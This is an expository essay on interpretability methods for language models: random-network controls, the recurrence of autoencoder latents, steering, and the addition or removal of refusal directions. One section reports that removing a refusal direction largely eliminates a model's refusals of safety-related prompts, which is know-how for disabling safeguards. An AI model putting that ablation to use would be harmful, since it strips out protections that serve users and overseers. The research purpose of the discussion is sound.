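Researchers call this kind of control a "dead salmon", after a brain-imaging experiment. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested each voxel, one of the small blocks that make up the image, for a response to the photographs. At a common threshold, which about one in a thousand unresponsive voxels would pass by chance, they found a cluster of active voxels in the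 salmon's brain cavity.

A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so at a threshold of 0.001, noise alone would make about $130{,}000 \times 0.001 = 130$ of them look active. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. *Go Figure* objects that people often cite the study as proof that brain imaging is unreliable, when its message was only that researchers should make this correction.

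*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In its example, a simple probe trained on the activations of a BERT language model with random weights could predict to some extent whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Probes, which have no sparsity penalty, can therefore also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests removes the easy cases, but in harder ones the effect is far above chance and no larger than in a random network.

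The salmon is only partly comparable to a random network. The scanner recorded only noise from the salmon's brain, while a random network responds to text in an orderly way. The Pythia model that received noise as input is a closer equivalent, and its labels scored no better than chance. The labeling procedure therefore passes the test that the uncorrected brain scans failed, but it fails a harder test in which the network has structure and none of it is learned.

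A random control that keeps the original embeddings tests whether a result was already present in them, and a partly trained network shows whether the result appeared early in training. In the table, restoring the original embeddings hardly changes the average label score, so the high scores didn't depend on the embeddings being trained.

The control is harder to pass for some concepts than for others. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that rare words in language tend to match meaningful concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not be rare. A latent for a single word is therefore little evidence of learning. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is much stronger evidence, because Templeton and colleagues found that it responds to pictures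 of the bridge as well as to its name, and it is hard to see why random weights would give a photograph and a phrase similar activations.

### Whether the latents come back

Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar control but looked at recurrence as well as labels. They repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same autoencoder settings. In the trained GPT-2, a large share of latents were stable over a wide range of cosine thresholds, meaning that they reappeared from nearly every seed. In the random GPT-2, this share collapsed and most latents were unstable.

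Label scores could still be high in the random network. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model predict from a latent's label whether a passage activated the latent, and counted the correct answers. They report choosing 12 of the 14 test passages because the latent was active there. A model that always answered yes would score 86%, so a high score is weak evidence that the label is right.

Recurrence distinguished the trained network from the random one, but labels didn't. This counts against the worry that autoencoders return similar directions whatever they are trained on, since those directions would be just as stable in a random network. It doesn't rule out every bias that the runs share, because an autoencoder can merge or absorb features only if the network has them. A random network has no feature for women's names, so a latent for women's names that skipped "Lily" in every run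 on the trained network would pass the control despite leaving out a name it should include.

The collapse may also depend on dictionary size. GPT-2 has about 50,000 different tokens, and these dictionaries had 16,384 latents, too few to give each token its own. Different runs may therefore have grouped the random network's tokens in different ways. The dictionaries that Heap and colleagues trained for Pythia 6.9B had about 262,000 latents, roughly five for every token. With that many, single-token latents might recur across seeds even in a random network. Checking this would require repeating the stability test at that size.

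### Hacking's criterion

In *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking describes a search for quarks in which physicists changed the electric charge on a metal ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. He concluded of the electrons and positrons that "if you can spray them then they are real". The careful version of this criterion is stricter. We have good reason to believe in a supposed entity once we understand its effects well enough to use it as a tool for studying something else. Experimenting *on* it doesn't commit us to its existence, since we may be wrong about what we are acting on.

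Steering is the nearest thing to spraying in a neural network. A researcher adds some amount of a latent's decoder direction $d$ to the activation while the network is running:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues showed that intervening on latents can change the behavior of a large production model. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Intervening on latents that seemed to represent deception, sycophancy and bias also changed the model's output in ways that fitted their labels. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into such latents, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

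These results show that the labels describe more than the text that activates a latent, but they fall short of Hacking's criterion. The physicists sprayed electrons they had not made, whereas a researcher who steers constructs a vector and adds it, often at a strength the network never produces. The outcome shows how later layers respond to that vector, but it doesn't show that the network uses the vector as a unit without intervention. Turning up a latent to see what happens is also an experiment on the latent, rather than a use of it to study something else. Researchers would come closer to meeting the criterion if, for example, they used a refusal latent to discover which requests a model treats as harmful, and other methods confirmed the findings.

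### Which latents can steer

Many latents are poor tools for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain some of the failures by distinguishing what activates a latent from what it does to the output. They sampled 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, using public dictionaries of about 16,000 latents. For each latent, they compared its decoder direction with the model's output weights to find the 20 tokens it should promote most. The *input score* is the fraction of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. For the *output score*, they strongly amplified the latent after the words "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the top token on the list became.

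Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. One from layer 8 was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Turning it up moderately had no clear effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school". One from layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up made the model write fluent sentences about hair. In general, latents in early layers had high input scores, those in late layers had high output scores, and those in the middle scored low on both.

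Arad and colleagues measured steering by counting how many of the 20 listed tokens appeared in each short text the model wrote. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Part of this gain comes from how they selected the latents, because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same 20 tokens. Bennett and colleagues warn of a similar problem in brain imaging, where researchers choose voxels by a statistic and then report an inflated value of that statistic.

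AxBench, a separate benchmark, gives a fairer test. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, selecting latents by output score raised the result from 0.29 to 0.55, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.08.

Steering from a late layer is also weak evidence about what the network has learned to use. Near the end of the network, adding $\alpha d$ changes the score of token $t$ by roughly

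$$\Delta \ell_t \approx \alpha\, w_t \cdot d$$

where $w_t$ is the vector of output weights for that token. This ignores a normalization step and any remaining layers. A direction close to the output weights for "hair" will therefore promote "hair" whether or not the network ever used that direction as a unit. A researcher could copy the direction from the output weights without training an autoencoder.

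A failure to steer is also hard to interpret. Later layers might use the "primary" latent to help compute what a sentence is about without making the model more likely to write "primary", and the output score would not detect that use.

### Many directions for refusal

Even when steering works, another direction might have worked as well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that latents close to the direction of a probe for the desired behavior tend to steer about equally well. It also finds that choosing the latents most strongly correlated with the behavior is not the best way to steer.

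Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found the same with directions that are much further apart. Earlier work had controlled refusal with a single direction. Joad and colleagues computed 11, each from a different set of prompts. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, while others were incomplete or asked for something only a human with a body could do. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

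They added the directions to the activations of three chat models and tested them on 200 prompts, half of which the models should refuse. All 11 directions had nearly the same effect. At higher strengths, the models refused more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information. Steering with a set of ten latents associated with each kind of refusal gave the same pattern.

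If so many directions can produce refusals, the fact that a latent does so doesn't show that it is *the* direction the network uses. But the 11 directions may have more in common than their angles suggest. If every pair of unit-length directions had a cosine of 0.5, we could write each as

$$r_i = \sqrt{0.5}\; s + \sqrt{0.5}\; u_i$$

where $s$ is the same for all of them and the $u_i$ are at right angles to it and to each other. Steering with strength $\alpha$ along any $r_i$ would then add about $0.71\alpha$ of $s$, and $s$ might be doing all the work.

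The way Joad and colleagues computed the directions could produce such a shared part. For ten of the 11, they subtracted the average activation on the same pool of harmless prompts. Subtracting one vector from two others gives differences with a cosine of 0.5 if all three vectors have the same length and are at right angles to each other. The shared subtraction wouldn't easily explain the pairs of directions that are almost perpendicular. Researchers could test this explanation by removing the shared part from each direction and steering with what is left. Whatever the result, a latent 60 degrees away from the direction that matters could still pass a steering test.

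### Removing a direction

Defenders of intervention can reply that removing a direction is more specific than adding one. To remove a unit-length direction $r$, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\, r$$

Suppose the network's refusals depend on a direction $u$, but the researcher uses a direction $r$ whose cosine with $u$ is $c$. Adding $\alpha r$ to an activation adds $\alpha c$ along $u$, so the researcher can compensate for the wrong direction by increasing $\alpha$. But removing $r$ from an activation that lies along $u$ leaves a fraction $1 - c^2$ of its component along $u$. For $c = 0.5$, 75% remains, and the researcher can't compensate because removal has no adjustable strength.

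Joad and colleagues' results partly support this reply. Adding the direction computed from safety prompts increased refusals in general. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals on most safety prompts, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. Removing the direction therefore revealed a difference between kinds of refusal that adding it had hidden. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompts reduced refusals of every kind.

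But a change in behavior may not show how much of the direction is left. By the same formula, removing Galichin and colleagues' combination of latents should have left about 74% of Gemma 2's refusal direction, yet it reduced safe responses as much as removing the whole direction did. The model may refuse only when the activation along this direction passes some threshold, so losing a quarter of it is enough to prevent refusal. In that case, the removal shows that the combination matters for refusal, but not that it is the right direction.

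A network can use a latent even if removing that latent changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks with several pathways that can each produce the same behavior, so that when researchers remove one, another compensates. Researchers can check for this by removing several candidates together, though a large enough removal will damage almost any behavior.

Researchers also have to be careful about how they remove a latent. Joad and colleagues encode the activation, set the chosen latents to zero, and give the network the decoded result. This also discards everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so some of the effect may come from the reconstruction error. Subtracting only the latent's own contribution, $f_i(x)\,d_i$, from the activation avoids this problem. Comparing the effect with that of removing random latents that are equally active is still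 worthwhile.

Checking several effects of removing a latent gives stronger evidence than measuring only one. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network uses a latent for plural nouns to choose verb forms. After "The keys to the cabinet", removing the latent should make "is" more likely and "are" less likely. It should do the same in other sentences with plural subjects, have little effect on sentences with singular subjects, and not affect what the model knows about cabinets. Many directions might produce one of these effects when removed, but few would produce them all. The full pattern would therefore be good evidence that the network uses the latent. It would also be close to what Hacking asks for, because the researcher would be using the latent to learn how the network handles grammar.

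### Testing the borders

The random-network control and interventions test different claims about a latent. The control shows that carrying information about the input is a low standard, because a random network's activations do this too. A better standard is whether the trained network represents something that the random one doesn't, and recurrence across seeds and activity on many related words both help to show this. Among these tests, removing a direction and finding a specific pattern of effects gives the best evidence that the network uses it. None of the tests reveals much about where a concept's borders lie, and steering reveals especially little because the researcher adds the direction whether or not the latent would have been active.

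An intervention can test whether a latent's border comes from the network or the autoencoder if it treats the latent and its decoder direction separately. Take the latent for women's names that skips "Lily". Setting this latent to zero does nothing to a sentence about Lily, because it is already inactive there, but the researcher can still remove its decoder direction from the activation, as in the formula for $x'$. Suppose this makes the model less likely to write "she" after other women's names. If it has the same effect after "Lily", the network treats Lily like the others, and the exception came from the autoencoder. If it has no effect after "Lily" and the model still writes "she", the network may handle that name separately, and the odd border could come from the network. The researcher should remove the direction from the whole activation, not just from one latent's contribution, because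 the separate latent for "Lily" may contain some of the same direction. The result could still mislead if another pathway supplies "she" for Lily, so repeating the test with other words that depend on the same category would help.
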